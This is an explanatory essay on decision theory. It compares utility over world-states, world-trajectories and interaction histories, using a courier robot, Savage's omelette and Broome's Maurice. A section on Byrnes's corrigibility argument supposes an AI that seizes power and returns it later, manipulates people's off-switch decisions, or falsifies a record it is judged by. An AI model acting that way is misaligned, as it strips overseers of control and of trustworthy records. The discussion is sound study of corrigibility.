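# Preferences over outcomes and preferences over trajectories: how much judgement each requires

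## Preferences, outcomes and trajectories defined

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) ought to choose among its options. Decision theorists describe what an agent wants as a ranking, usually of outcomes, which are the results its actions may lead to. They can also rank trajectories, which are whole courses of events from start to finish, so that how a result came about counts as well as the result itself.

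The two kinds of ranking require different amounts of judgement. Before anyone can rank outcomes, someone has to decide what counts as an outcome, which differences between outcomes matter, and how to tell whether an outcome has occurred. A ranking of trajectories can leave all of that open because it may depend on anything that happens, but for the same reason it rules out no behaviour until someone adds limits to it.

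Suppose a shop loads a parcel into a courier robot on Thursday morning and instructs it to deliver the parcel to a customer by Friday. A human courier given the same instruction would know how to follow it, mostly from experience of making deliveries. But an engineer who builds the robot has to turn the instruction into a ranking that a machine can use.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) roughly defines preferring one option to another as taking the first to be more desirable or more choice-worthy. Most philosophers understand a preference as a judgement that explains what the agent chooses. Economists of the "revealed preference" school mean only the pattern of choices itself. Their definition is tempting to apply to a robot, because its choices are what an onlooker can see.

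The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reserves the word "outcome" for the objects of non-instrumental preference, the things an agent wants for their own sake. The robot prefers ringing a bell to driving past it only because of where the parcel is likely to end up, so ringing the bell is an act and the parcel's ending up with the customer is an outcome. The same entry uses "state" for a feature of the world that the agent does not control, such as whether the customer is at home. A *world-state*, by contrast, is a complete description of the world at one moment, so it includes whatever the agent has changed.

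Suppose that by Friday night the parcel will be with the customer (best), with a neighbour (acceptable), or still in the bay (worst). On Friday afternoon the robot has time to ring only one bell. The neighbour is certainly in and will take the parcel. The customer is in with probability 0.6, and if nobody answers, the parcel stays in the bay. The ranking of the three outcomes is compatible with ringing either bell, because it does not specify how much better one outcome is than the next.

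Decision theorists therefore extend preferences from outcomes to *lotteries*. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Ringing the customer's bell is a lottery with 0.6 on "customer" and 0.4 on "bay". Ringing the neighbour's bell is also a lottery, with all its probability on "neighbour". A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its number.

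### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer to why any agent's preferences should fit such a formula in 1944. They set out conditions on preferences between lotteries and proved that preferences which meet the conditions fit the formula. The usual modern presentation has four conditions.

*Completeness* requires that, given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Indifference is itself a judgement, and *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes it from having no preference at all. For example, someone may be equally happy with an apple or a banana but have no way to weigh justice against mercy. The axiom is easier to accept when the options are similar. It is much less obvious that a rational agent must be able to compare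 two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

An agent's preferences are *transitive* if, whenever it likes A at least as much as B and B at least as much as C, it also likes A at least as much as C. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with circular preferences can be caught in a money pump, where it pays for a series of trades that brings it back to where it began.

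*Continuity* means that if the agent ranks B between A and C, it finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B. For the courier, some chance of reaching the customer, with the parcel left in the bay otherwise, is as good as certain delivery to the neighbour. People resist the axiom when C is terrible, and many would refuse any gamble that risked their life for ten dollars. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, most of them would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, even though crossing carries a small chance of death.

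*Independence* means that mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, does not change which of the two the agent prefers. Suppose the robot has a one in ten chance of breaking down on the way, whichever bell it is heading for. A breakdown would leave the parcel in the bay under either plan, so it gives no reason to switch plans. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, explain the axiom with a coin that has landed but nobody has seen. If it landed on one side, the choice makes no difference, so the agent may as well choose as if it landed on the other. Of the four axioms, people most famously violate this one, in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the early 1950s.

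The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has the higher expected utility. The robot only has to choose as if it calculated expected utilities, whether or not it contains a table of utilities or does any multiplication.

The proof also shows how to assign the utilities. The best outcome, the customer, gets 1 and the worst, the bay, gets 0. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the robot is indifferent between the neighbour for sure and a gamble that gives the customer with probability p and the bay otherwise. The neighbour's utility is p. If p is 0.7, then on Friday afternoon ringing the neighbour's bell has an expected utility of 0.7 and ringing the customer's has 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so the robot rings the neighbour's. If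 p is 0.5, the robot rings the customer's, even though it ranks the three outcomes in the same order.

The choice of 1 and 0 for the end points was arbitrary. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes no preference. The theorem guarantees that the preferences otherwise determine the utilities.

### What the theorem takes as given

Every statement of the theorem starts with a given set of outcomes. In a short summary of the result, Demski builds up gambles "starting with some set of outcomes", and the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens by supposing a finite set of them. The axioms constrain preferences between lotteries over the outcomes somebody has listed, but not which outcomes belong on the list, so they apply equally to a silly list and a sensible one.

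Someone chose the three outcomes listed above in the same way. The list has no entry for a parcel on the doormat and doesn't separate Thursday delivery from Friday delivery. An engineer who cared about either would have written a longer list, and the theorem would have applied to that list too.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh state the axioms for an arbitrary set of outcomes, then let the outcomes be trajectories. A trajectory is a finite sequence of steps, each of which records a state, the action the agent took in it and the state that followed. The theorem carries over with no further assumption, but they point out that it now treats each trajectory as an entirely separate item. Even if two trajectories agree in every step but the last, the utility of one places no constraint on the utility of the other.

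Ngo (2019) concludes in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that no theorem of this family requires an agent's utility function to range over states of the world rather than over whole courses of events. Anyone who thinks that capable agents will care about states therefore needs some other reason to think so.

### World-states, world-trajectories and interaction histories

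Three candidates for the set of outcomes recur in the literature.

The smallest set consists of world-states, which Ngo describes as snapshots of the universe at a single instant. A ranking of world-states can rank a parcel in the customer's hall differently from a parcel in the bay. It can reflect how the parcel got to the hall only if the journey has left a trace, such as a dent in the box or an entry in a log.

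A *world-trajectory* is the sequence of world-states from beginning to end, whether or not the agent observes them. There is a new world-state at every moment, but only one world-trajectory ever occurs. A ranking of world-trajectories can favour a parcel that stayed dry throughout over one that got soaked and dried out again, even if the two are indistinguishable by Friday night. (Ngo later noted that he was no longer confident in the two definitions of coherent behaviour that he had built on these notions. The notions themselves are not affected.)

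An *interaction history* is the alternating sequence of an agent's observations and actions. An *observation* is what the agent's sensors deliver at one step, and an *action* is what the agent does in response. The history includes nothing else about the world. Bowling and colleagues define goals as preferences over lotteries on such histories, without reference to the environment. The goal determines which histories are desirable, and the environment limits which of them can happen.

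A *policy* is a rule for choosing the agent's action, possibly at random, after every possible interaction history, including the latest observation. A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every history. That probability is the product, over all steps, of the chance that the environment produces the observation at that step and the chance that the policy responds with the action taken. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a lottery over histories.

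A toy version of the courier's errand shows how much the three sets differ in size. The model represents only whether the parcel is with the customer, with the neighbour or in the robot's cargo bay. The errand lasts two days. Each day the robot reads a sensor in the bay, which shows "full" or "empty", and then takes one of two actions, ringing the customer's bell or ringing the neighbour's.

A utility function over final states needs 3 numbers, one for each place. A utility function over world-trajectories needs 3 × 3 = 9, because the parcel can be in any of three places on Thursday night and again on Friday night. A utility function over interaction histories needs 4 × 4 = 16, because each of the two days has four possible combinations of two readings and two actions. In general, the number of histories is (observations × actions) raised to the power of the number of steps.

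| Set of outcomes | One member of the set | Two days | Ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final world-states | parcel with the neighbour | 3 | 3 |
| World-trajectories | in the bay on Thursday night, with the customer on Friday night | 9 | 59,049 |
| Interaction histories | "full", ring customer; "empty", ring neighbour | 16 | 1,048,576 |

The engineer can choose the zero and the unit for each set freely, which settles two of its numbers. That leaves one decision about the three final states, namely how good the neighbour is, and fourteen about the histories. Some of the fourteen concern events that will almost never happen. For example, a history can start with "empty" on Thursday morning, when the shop has just loaded the parcel, only if the sensor is broken. Bowling and colleagues include such histories because they define goals before specifying any environment, whereas Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh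 admit only trajectories that have some chance of occurring.

The larger set of 16 numbers lets the engineer reward the robot for trying the customer before the neighbour, or for never ringing the same bell twice. Utility functions over histories are so flexible that any behaviour maximises at least one of them.

Two errands with the same interaction history can end in different states, so the 16 histories are not a finer version of the 3 states. Suppose the sensor reads "full" on both mornings and the robot rings the customer's bell both times. Whether or not the customer answers on Friday, the history is the same, because the errand stops before the robot takes another reading. A utility function over histories has to give both endings the same number, while a utility function over final states can give them different numbers.

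### Two questions about the parcel

On a real street, a parcel can be in more than three places. If the shop wants its parcel delivered by Friday, the robot might leave it at the door, hand it to a neighbour, or give it to the customer in exchange for a signature. A shop that sells paperbacks may be content with any of these. A pharmacy will probably insist on a signature, and may want to know whose it is. The word "deliver" doesn't specify which of these count. The four axioms don't either, because they apply equally well whether the list of outcomes treats all three as one outcome or keeps them separate.

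It is also hard to verify that the delivery happened. The cargo bay is empty after each of the three, but also after a theft. A photograph can show a box on a step at 4:10, but not who picked it up at 4:15. The customer could settle the matter by telephone, but only if they answer and mean the same thing by "delivered" as the shop does.

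## Outcomes as states of the world at one moment

The shop could try to avoid an argument about the word "deliver" by ranking the ways the world might be at a chosen moment, say midnight on Friday. Outcomes would then be world-states, which is the narrowest reading of "outcome" and a common starting point in artificial intelligence. *Agent Design Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, defines a simple goal as a proposition that an agent wants to be true in a final state. For example, an agent whose goal is to get Sam coffee wants to reach a state where Sam has coffee.

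Whether the agent brewed the coffee or took it from a colleague's desk matters only through traces such as a colleague with no coffee.

The same idea appears in attempts to define a perfectly goal-directed machine. The online essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* describes such a machine as one that approximately maximises the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states, though it questions whether people or animals work this way.

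### Ngo's first definition of coherent behaviour

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to an agent's preferences at a single time, including preferences between lotteries that nobody will ever offer it. Someone watching a robot instead sees a series of actual choices spread over days. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo therefore looked for a definition of coherence that would apply to observed behaviour over time. The first of his two definitions takes outcomes to be world-states.

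Under this definition, whenever the agent acts it chooses between lotteries over states. Its behaviour is coherent if all its choices fit some set of preferences that obeys the axioms, and if the matching utility function also satisfies the Bellman equation, which links the value of each state to the values of the states that can follow it:

V(s) = u(s) + max over actions a of ( Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) )

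Here u(s) is the value of state s, which is fixed however the agent got there. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and the sum runs over every possible next state. V(s) is the total value of being in s, which is u(s) plus the value the agent can expect from the best course of action starting there. A coherent agent always takes the action that gives the maximum.

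The courier's errand illustrates the equation. Suppose the robot can ring one bell on each of the two days, the neighbour is always in, and the customer is in with probability 0.6 each day, independently. A complete description of the world includes the date, so the engineer can assign a value of 1 to states at Friday midnight in which the customer has the parcel, 0.7 to those in which the neighbour has it, and 0 to every other state.

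The calculation works backwards from the deadline. If the parcel is still in the bay on Friday afternoon, the robot's best option is to ring the neighbour's bell, as before, so its position is worth 0.7. On Thursday, ringing the neighbour's bell is worth 0.7, while ringing the customer's is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, because a failed attempt still leaves Friday. The robot therefore tries the customer on Thursday and, if nobody answers, the neighbour on Friday.

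The utility function doesn't reward the robot for trying the customer first. The robot does so only because that gives the best chance of a good outcome at midnight on Friday. If a flat battery had kept it in the shop all Thursday, it would still go to the neighbour on Friday, because the parcel's prospects would be the same as after a failed attempt. A shop that had promised every customer at least one delivery attempt would want the robot to go to the customer instead. But under Ngo's definition, past events can affect a choice only by providing information about the present or future state. If Thursday left no trace that the engineer's values take into account, the promise has no effect on what the robot does.

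Ngo assumes that time goes on for ever and that the agent doesn't discount, so it gives later states the same weight as earlier ones. He then has to stipulate that no state has infinite expected utility. The courier example meets this condition because only Friday midnight counts. If the engineer had credited the robot with 1 for every day the customer had the parcel and 0.7 for every day the neighbour had it, both totals would be infinite and the equation could not rank them.

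### A book, a song and a promise

Ngo's main objection to his own definition is that it excludes ordinary goals. Suppose an author wants to write a book that someone will read in every year of the next thousand. At the end of the thousandth year, the world may contain many copies but no trace of whether anyone read one in year 412, and any records that do survive might be forgeries. Looking at an earlier moment doesn't help, because the state of the world in year 412 can't settle whether anyone will read the book in year 413.

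Crediting the author with 1 for each year in which someone reads the book gives the wrong goal, even though the Bellman equation adds up the fixed values of all the states the world passes through. An author credited this way would count 999 years out of a thousand as almost complete success, and would work just as hard to find a reader in year 900 whether or not the chain had broken in year 412.

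Other yearly values don't help. Suppose the goal covers only two years, the author assigns 1 to having a reader in both years and 0 to anything less, and the second year's state retains no trace of the first. If each total is the sum of its yearly values, the totals for "both years" and "neither year" must add up to the same number as the totals for "first year only" and "second year only", because both pairs contain the same four yearly values. But the author's totals add up to 1 + 0 for the first pair and 0 + 0 for the second, so no yearly values can produce them.

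The AI researcher Rohin Shah gave Ngo another example, of a person who wants to play all of a great song. This person would not be satisfied with playing only the final note while falsely believing they had played the rest. By the final note, any earlier notes would have faded, and the player's fingers and memories could be the same whether or not they had played the whole song.

Ngo thinks that people who judge actions by duties or by character care more about whole courses of events than about states, and that almost everyone reasons in those ways some of the time. He also mentions the AI services proposed by the engineer Eric Drexler, each of which does its job within limits on time and resources. It is hard to tell from a snapshot whether a time limit was met. If the shop allows the courier robot an hour for each parcel, the clock at the moment of delivery shows when the robot finished,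 but somebody also has to know when it started.

### Remaining in control and ending up in control

Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & corrigibility* (2021) gives an example with more at stake. It concerns corrigible AI, meaning AI that doesn't try to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals. Such an AI might aim for "the humans will remain in control", or it might aim for the humans to ultimately wind up in control. It could achieve the second goal by taking power from people now and handing it back much later.

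Someone who ranked only the possible worlds of the year 3000 might be unable to distinguish the two, since people would be running things in both. Picking an earlier date doesn't help, because the AI could return power just before that date or take power just after it.

A commenter on Byrnes's post objected that this goal is still a preference about states, namely that humans be in control at every future moment. The objection is stronger here than for the book, because losing control for a year is plausibly bad in itself, and an engineer could attach a fixed penalty to every year in which it happens. But adding up penalties changes the goal. An AI that minimised the expected total would accept one certain year without human control to avoid a 50% chance of ten such years. Someone who wanted unbroken control would take the gamble, because the other option guarantees a break.

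Another commenter doubted that even a full record of events could show whether people were in control. Whether people can switch an AI off depends on what would happen if somebody tried, and in most courses of events nobody tries. Byrnes suggested ranking the possibilities: best, nobody presses the off-switch; next, somebody presses it and the AI turns off; worst, somebody presses it and the AI keeps running. The commenter replied that an AI with this ranking would have a reason to manipulate people's decisions about pressing the switch. Under the ranking, it is enough that the AI turns off whenever somebody presses the switch, but people who want control want the press to cause the AI to turn off. Byrnes accepted that the concept he had in mind involves causes as well as counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened if something had gone differently.

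### Where does a course of action end?

Byrnes's own definition of a preference over future states is wider than a ranking of snapshots at one date. Suppose an agent is choosing between two courses of action, A and B. If it has a preference over future states, it decides by the state of the world after the course of action is finished, and in the central cases long after. With any other kind of preference, the decision may depend on anything at all, including what happens along the way. (He first called these other preferences "preferences over trajectories", then dropped the phrase because it confused his readers.)

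A preference purely over future states, as Byrnes uses the term, may concern more than one date. An agent may care about the universe in both 3000 and 4000, for example, as long as moments during the course of action don't play a big part in its decision. Preferring to hold one's fork in the left hand or to tell people what is on one's mind doesn't meet this condition.

The commenter who objected about human control asked why dates during the action can't count if several dates can. The question is fair, and it raises a harder one, because someone has to decide when the action ends. The courier's errand might end when the parcel leaves the bay, when the robot gets back to the shop, or when it has recharged for the next trip. A machine that runs without a break may never finish, and then there is no state after the action for it to have preferences about.

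The end point also depends on which plan the agent chooses. Suppose an agent cares about the year 3000, and one of its plans finishes in 2900 and another in 3500. The year 3000 falls after the first plan ends but during the second, so the same preference is over future states when the agent considers the first plan and about what happens during the action when it considers the second.

When asked why "long after" should matter more than "outside the agent", Byrnes accepted both criteria and explained that he had long-term plans in mind. In his comparison, an agent with preferences about the world in ten years would probably gather power and resources along the way, so an onlooker could guess that it was pursuing some goal. An agent with preferences about the next five seconds would look much less goal-directed, and one with preferences about what it is doing right now would not look goal-directed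 at all. This makes the distinction a matter of degree. It works well enough for predicting behaviour in clear cases, but it gives no procedure for dividing a continuous activity into an action and its aftermath.

Dividing time into states raises a similar difficulty. One commenter describes a pupil's school day. If each lesson counts as a state, a pupil who loves history and arranges to end up in that class has a preference over states, while a pupil who wants an evenly balanced day has a preference over trajectories. Within the subject matter of the history lesson, though, the natural states are periods such as the Iron Age, not hours. Treating a state as a strict snapshot avoids having to choose how to divide time, but it also makes the book harder to describe, because reading it takes longer than an instant.

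It isn't clear that anyone expects an agent to care only about future states, and pure preferences of this kind may be mostly a simplification for thought experiments. Byrnes attributes the expectation to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once suggested picturing an AI that maximises paperclips as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips later. A commenter pointed out that a formal paper on corrigibility, from work Byrnes had cited, defines utility over an action, an observation and a second action, which is the complete history of its three-step scenario. Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom and doom 2* (2025), which discusses "pure" and "impure" consequentialists, and a commenter there again disputed his reading of Yudkowsky.

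### Writing the past into the state

A state of the world at one moment may not include the events that led to it, but it can contain records of them, as another commenter on Byrnes's post observed. The commenter imagined a world with an author's logbook in which every event appears as it happens. An agent could then satisfy a preference about the past by caring about what the logbook contains in the far future.

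The parcel can be in any one of 3 places on Friday night. If each final state also includes a correct note of where the parcel was on Thursday night, there are 3 × 3 = 9 possible final states, the same as the number of world-trajectories. With a complete and accurate record, every final state matches exactly one trajectory, so anyone can rewrite a ranking of trajectories as a ranking of final states.

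Most goals need much less than a complete record. A full list of which years had a reader would distinguish 2 to the power of 1,000 cases, but the author needs only one extra item in the state, a "yes" that changes permanently to "no" after the first year without a reader. The song needs only a marker of how far through the score the player has actually got. Adding these items is efficient, but it requires the kind of decision that naming a moment was supposed to avoid. Somebody has to decide that the unbroken chain of readers is what matters about the past, and whether a person who gives up after the first chapter counts as a reader.

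If the record is part of the physical world, an agent that wants a good record can falsify it. If the record is only a term in the engineer's mathematics, it is true by definition and nobody can tamper with it, but the "state" then describes more than the world at one moment.

Byrnes makes a similar point with two extreme cases. If the agent can hack the logbook, it will, and it will look like any other agent pursuing a future state. If the logbook is perfect and unbreachable, he thinks it is more helpful to describe the agent as having preferences over the history of the universe, and to treat the logbook as a detail of how the agent is built. He doubts that anyone would build an AI with a literal logbook.

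The commenter's defence was that the real world is full of records, and that nobody could alter them all consistently and in secret. This is plausible for large events. A machine that took control away from humanity for a century would have trouble removing every sign of it. But one person reading one book in year 412 leaves very little evidence, and it can disappear without anybody tampering with it.

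Agents already carry a record of the past in their memory, but standard models of decisions under uncertainty usually leave memory out of the state. Ngo argues for including it when judging coherence. Otherwise, an agent that left a good place for one it knew to be bad, learned something there and came back would count as incoherent, even though the trip might have been worthwhile. But including memory doesn't solve the problem in the song example, because that example is about a player who misremembers the earlier notes.

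### Does physics already keep the record?

A more ambitious repair doesn't need the logbook. In quantum mechanics an isolated system evolves reversibly, so two different pasts never lead to exactly the same present. If that holds for the universe as a whole (or for the multiverse, as Ngo adds), its complete state in a thousand years contains enough information to determine whether anybody read the book in year 412. Every preference about the past would then be a preference about the present, provided the present is described in enough detail.

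Ngo replies by limiting his claim to things visible at a large scale, because he doesn't think our expectations about advanced AI should depend on such low-level features of physics. He also points out that if the objection succeeds, preferences over world-states have all the same problems as preferences over world-trajectories.

His second reply is stronger because it accepts, for the sake of argument, that each final state corresponds to exactly one history. A ranking of final states could then favour any history, so it would rule out no more behaviour than a ranking of trajectories does. One of Byrnes's commenters shows how to build such a ranking by giving 0 to every state that appears in a highly ranked trajectory and −1 to every other state. An agent that maximised this would act like an agent with preferences over trajectories. States described in this much detail also never recur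 exactly, which makes it difficult to decide when two outcomes are the same.

Byrnes accepts that ranking the possible states of the world at midnight on 1 January 2050 is equivalent to ranking the possible histories up to that midnight, but he calls this an irrelevant technicality. A preference for telling the truth right now would become an unfathomably complicated preference about the positions of atoms in 2050. He therefore doesn't rule out a utility function over future states that could make an AI corrigible, but he thinks there may be none that anyone could realistically define.

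The author faces the same difficulty. Some of the microscopic states the universe might be in a thousand years from now follow from histories in which the author has readers throughout that time. An ordinary observer couldn't tell those states from the others, and the only practical way to specify them is to describe the thousand years that led to them.

The commenter who proposed the logbook reached a different conclusion than Byrnes did. He or she suggested ranking outcomes and including as much of the past in each outcome's description as the goal requires, rather than choosing between states and trajectories. For the book, the description would include a thousand years of readers but not unrelated details of their lives.

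## Which differences make two outcomes different

If an outcome includes a thousand years of readers but not the rest of those readers' lives, somebody has decided which differences matter. Philosophers call that decision *individuation*. Short lists about the present depend on it too. The courier robot's list of three outcomes counts every delivered parcel as the same outcome, whether it arrives wet or dry.

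### Savage's omelette

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), the statistician Leonard Savage gave the standard account of how outcomes fit into a decision. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. The agent is unsure which state is actual and doesn't control it. Savage's example is an omelette, which Jeffrey (1977) uses to examine the theory in *Savage's Omelet*.

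A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl and will go to waste if he doesn't use it. He can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away without looking. Each act has one result if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, so there are six possible results.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
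|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Having to wash the saucer is a small detail, but without it the man would have nothing to decide, because using the saucer would be at least as good as either alternative whether the egg was good or rotten. In the bottom row, two five-egg omelettes also count as different outcomes because the discarded egg is good in one case and rotten in the other, although a man who throws it away without looking never finds out which it was.

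The table leaves out who will eat the omelette and whether it will burn. A six-egg omelette counts as an outcome only because the table omits such details. When they are included, the omelette is a lottery, with some chance of a good meal and some chance of a ruined pan. Savage called a problem limited in this way a *small world* and the world in all its detail the *grand world*.

Savage introduced the issue with two proverbs, which his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). "Look before you leap" stands for the approach Savage was examining, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposing one. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, people can always look before they leap in a small world, but a large world contains some bridges that they can't cross until they come to them.

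In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) reports that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use his theory outside a small world. Binmore adds that Savage's modern followers treat the theory as the rational way to choose in all circumstances. If Savage was right, somebody has to set the limits of the problem before applying the axioms. A person can satisfy every axiom and still forget something important, such as a guest's allergy to eggs.

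### Propositions in place of outcomes

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory doesn't require a separate list of outcomes. In Savage's theory, people have beliefs about states and desires about outcomes, so whoever describes a problem must first sort its features into these two categories. In Jeffrey's theory, beliefs, desires and choices all concern propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. A person can then both believe that it will rain tomorrow and want it to rain, as *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) explains.

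Jeffrey assigned each proposition a desirability, which is an average over the more specific ways in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ | p)

The propositions pᵢ divide p into cases, exactly one of which holds if p is true. P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of case pᵢ given that p is true.

Suppose the shop's engineer divides "the parcel is delivered" into three cases. The customer has it (desirability 1), a neighbour has it (0.7), or it is on the doorstep (0.2). If their probabilities given delivery are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the desirability of "delivered" is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.75. Dividing the doorstep case into wet and dry parcels would leave the total at 0.75 as long as the two new values averaged to 0.2. Mamou calls this partition invariance, because the result is the same however the proposition is divided.

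The engineer can therefore start with a coarse description and refine it later, which is an advantage over a fixed list. But an engineer who writes down 0.75 without thinking about doorsteps has still made a judgement about them, because the number is right only if it matches the average the engineer would have reached by considering every case.

### Inferring outcomes from choices

Perhaps nobody needs to list the relevant differences in advance. In *Constructive Decision Theory*, Blume, Easley and Halpern (2009) start with the options and derive the states and outcomes from the agent's preferences. Their reason is that people choose between options such as "buy 100 shares of IBM", which come without states or outcomes attached.

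Blume and colleagues treat an agent's options as short computer programs. Each program combines basic actions with tests, which are yes-or-no questions about the world in a fixed language. A program for the courier might be "if it is raining, take the parcel to the neighbour; otherwise leave it on the step". They prove that an agent's ranking of such programs obeys a condition called cancellation exactly when it can be represented as a ranking by expected utility, using some set of states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities. If the agent can't compare some of the programs, the representation may need several probability or utility functions.

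The simplest form of cancellation concerns two rows that contain the same options in different orders. Suppose that in every pair except the last, the agent likes the top option at least as much as the one below it. Then in the last pair, it must like the bottom option at least as much as the top one. For example, suppose the top row is A, B, C and the bottom row is B, C, A. If the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must like A at least as much as C, which is transitivity. The theorem uses a stronger version, which requires only that the two rows contain the same basic actions for each possible combination of test results.

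In their proof, Blume and colleagues use the freedom to choose the outcomes. They first find utilities that depend on the state as well as the action, so leaving a parcel on the step might be worth more in dry weather than in rain. They then change the set of outcomes until an ordinary utility function fits. For example, a wet parcel on the step and a dry one could become two outcomes, each with its own fixed value.

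They think explaining choices by beliefs and desires makes sense here only if the list of outcomes "has some justification external to our theory". The agent's choices also fit many different lists and sets of numbers. Where a natural list exists, such as the possible payouts on an insurance policy, they take it as given, but they then need extra axioms, including one that requires the agent to rank those payouts in the same order whatever the tests show.

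The approach is more useful for explaining why people disagree about whether two descriptions mean the same thing. Blume and colleagues discuss a 1982 experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. Some people read that, of 100 patients who had surgery, 90 survived the period after the operation, 68 were alive after a year and 34 after five years. The figures for radiation were 100, 77 and 22. Other people read the same results as numbers of deaths. Only 18% of those shown survival figures chose radiation, compared with 44% of those shown deaths.

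An experimenter who treats "90 live" and "10 die" as the same will conclude that people who choose differently under the two descriptions are inconsistent. Under the approach of Blume and colleagues, the descriptions may not be equivalent in a person's view of the world, and then the different choices break no axiom. Such an experiment therefore tests both whether people maximise expected utility and whether they understand the problem as the experimenter does.

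### Maurice's holiday

Transitivity still applies when outcomes are derived from choices, so a person with circular preferences needs another explanation. The philosopher John Broome invented such a person, called Maurice, and Filipović (2024) examines his case in detail in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*.

Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But if the choice is between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering. His preferences form a cycle:

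home > Rome > mountaineering > home

Maurice can explain this. Cities bore him, so he prefers home to Rome. Mountains frighten him, so he prefers Rome to mountaineering. But he doesn't want to be a coward, and he thinks staying at home to avoid the mountains would be cowardly. He doesn't think going to Rome instead would be cowardly, because he sees that as a cultured choice.

His explanation is reasonable enough to make it hard to call him irrational. It also suggests that the list of three holidays was too short. Staying at home without being a coward is one outcome, and staying at home as a coward is another. With four outcomes instead of three, his ranking becomes:

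home, not a coward > Rome > mountaineering > home, a coward

This ranking has a top and a bottom, and a utility function can represent it with the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0. Filipović calls the change from three outcomes to four *reindividuation*. It works because cowardice affected only one of Maurice's three comparisons, and the new list makes it part of the description of home in every comparison. Other people could easily have preferences with the same structure, since they need only care about two or more things, at least one of which matters only when they compare particular options.

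The longer list is still necessary even with Jeffrey's averages. If Maurice thought he was equally likely to be a coward or not when he stayed at home, plain "home" would have a desirability of 1.5. That would put it below Rome and above mountaineering, reversing both of the choices he actually makes about home. The average doesn't match his choices because Maurice always knows which alternative he is turning down, and therefore whether staying at home would be cowardly.

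Someone could object that he should take the offer of "staying at home" at face value, whatever it implies about his courage. Mamou replies that this requirement would concern understanding language, not rationality. An agent who needed to know the exact scope of every offer would be odd, but not irrational.

### Herb's shares

Filipović gives the same treatment to a less sympathetic character. Herb is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen, and all he wants is the highest return. He likes the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault, but hates it when the alternative is Volkswagen. He also hates the idea of buying Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault. His preferences form a cycle:

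Fiat > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat

Splitting Fiat in two repairs it:

Fiat when the alternative is Renault > Renault > Volkswagen > Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen

Herb's preferences are now transitive, although nothing about the companies' prospects has changed and he has no better reason for his choices than before.

The same method works for a cycle of any length. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and so on down to Z, but prefers Z to A. We can replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is Z". The first goes at the top of the ranking and the second at the bottom, with everything else between them in its original order. No outcome now appears twice, so the ranking has no cycle.

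Several overlapping cycles are no harder to remove. Three options give three possible pairs, and splitting every option by its alternative gives six outcomes, such as "home when the alternative is Rome". Each of the six appears in only one pair. A utility function can assign 1 to whichever outcome the agent chooses from each pair and 0 to the one it rejects, and it will fit every possible pattern of choices. (Shah's argument that any behaviour maximises some utility function applies the same move to whole histories.)

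Transitivity rules out nothing if anyone may split outcomes in this way. Broome called attention to the problem because it threatens a popular view of rationality that philosophers trace to David Hume. On the moderate version, no preference is irrational by itself, and a person can go wrong only by having inconsistent preferences. Someone who holds this view can't object that Herb's feelings about Fiat are silly. They can object only that his preferences are inconsistent, and splitting the outcomes removes the inconsistency.

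Filipović chose transitivity because it is the simplest axiom, but he notes that independence and continuity have the same problem. Someone who turns down a guaranteed prize for a gamble, and loses, may regard "nothing, when I could have had the prize" as worse than plain "nothing". Counting these as different outcomes can remove a violation of independence, whether or not the regret is reasonable.

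### Which splits should count?

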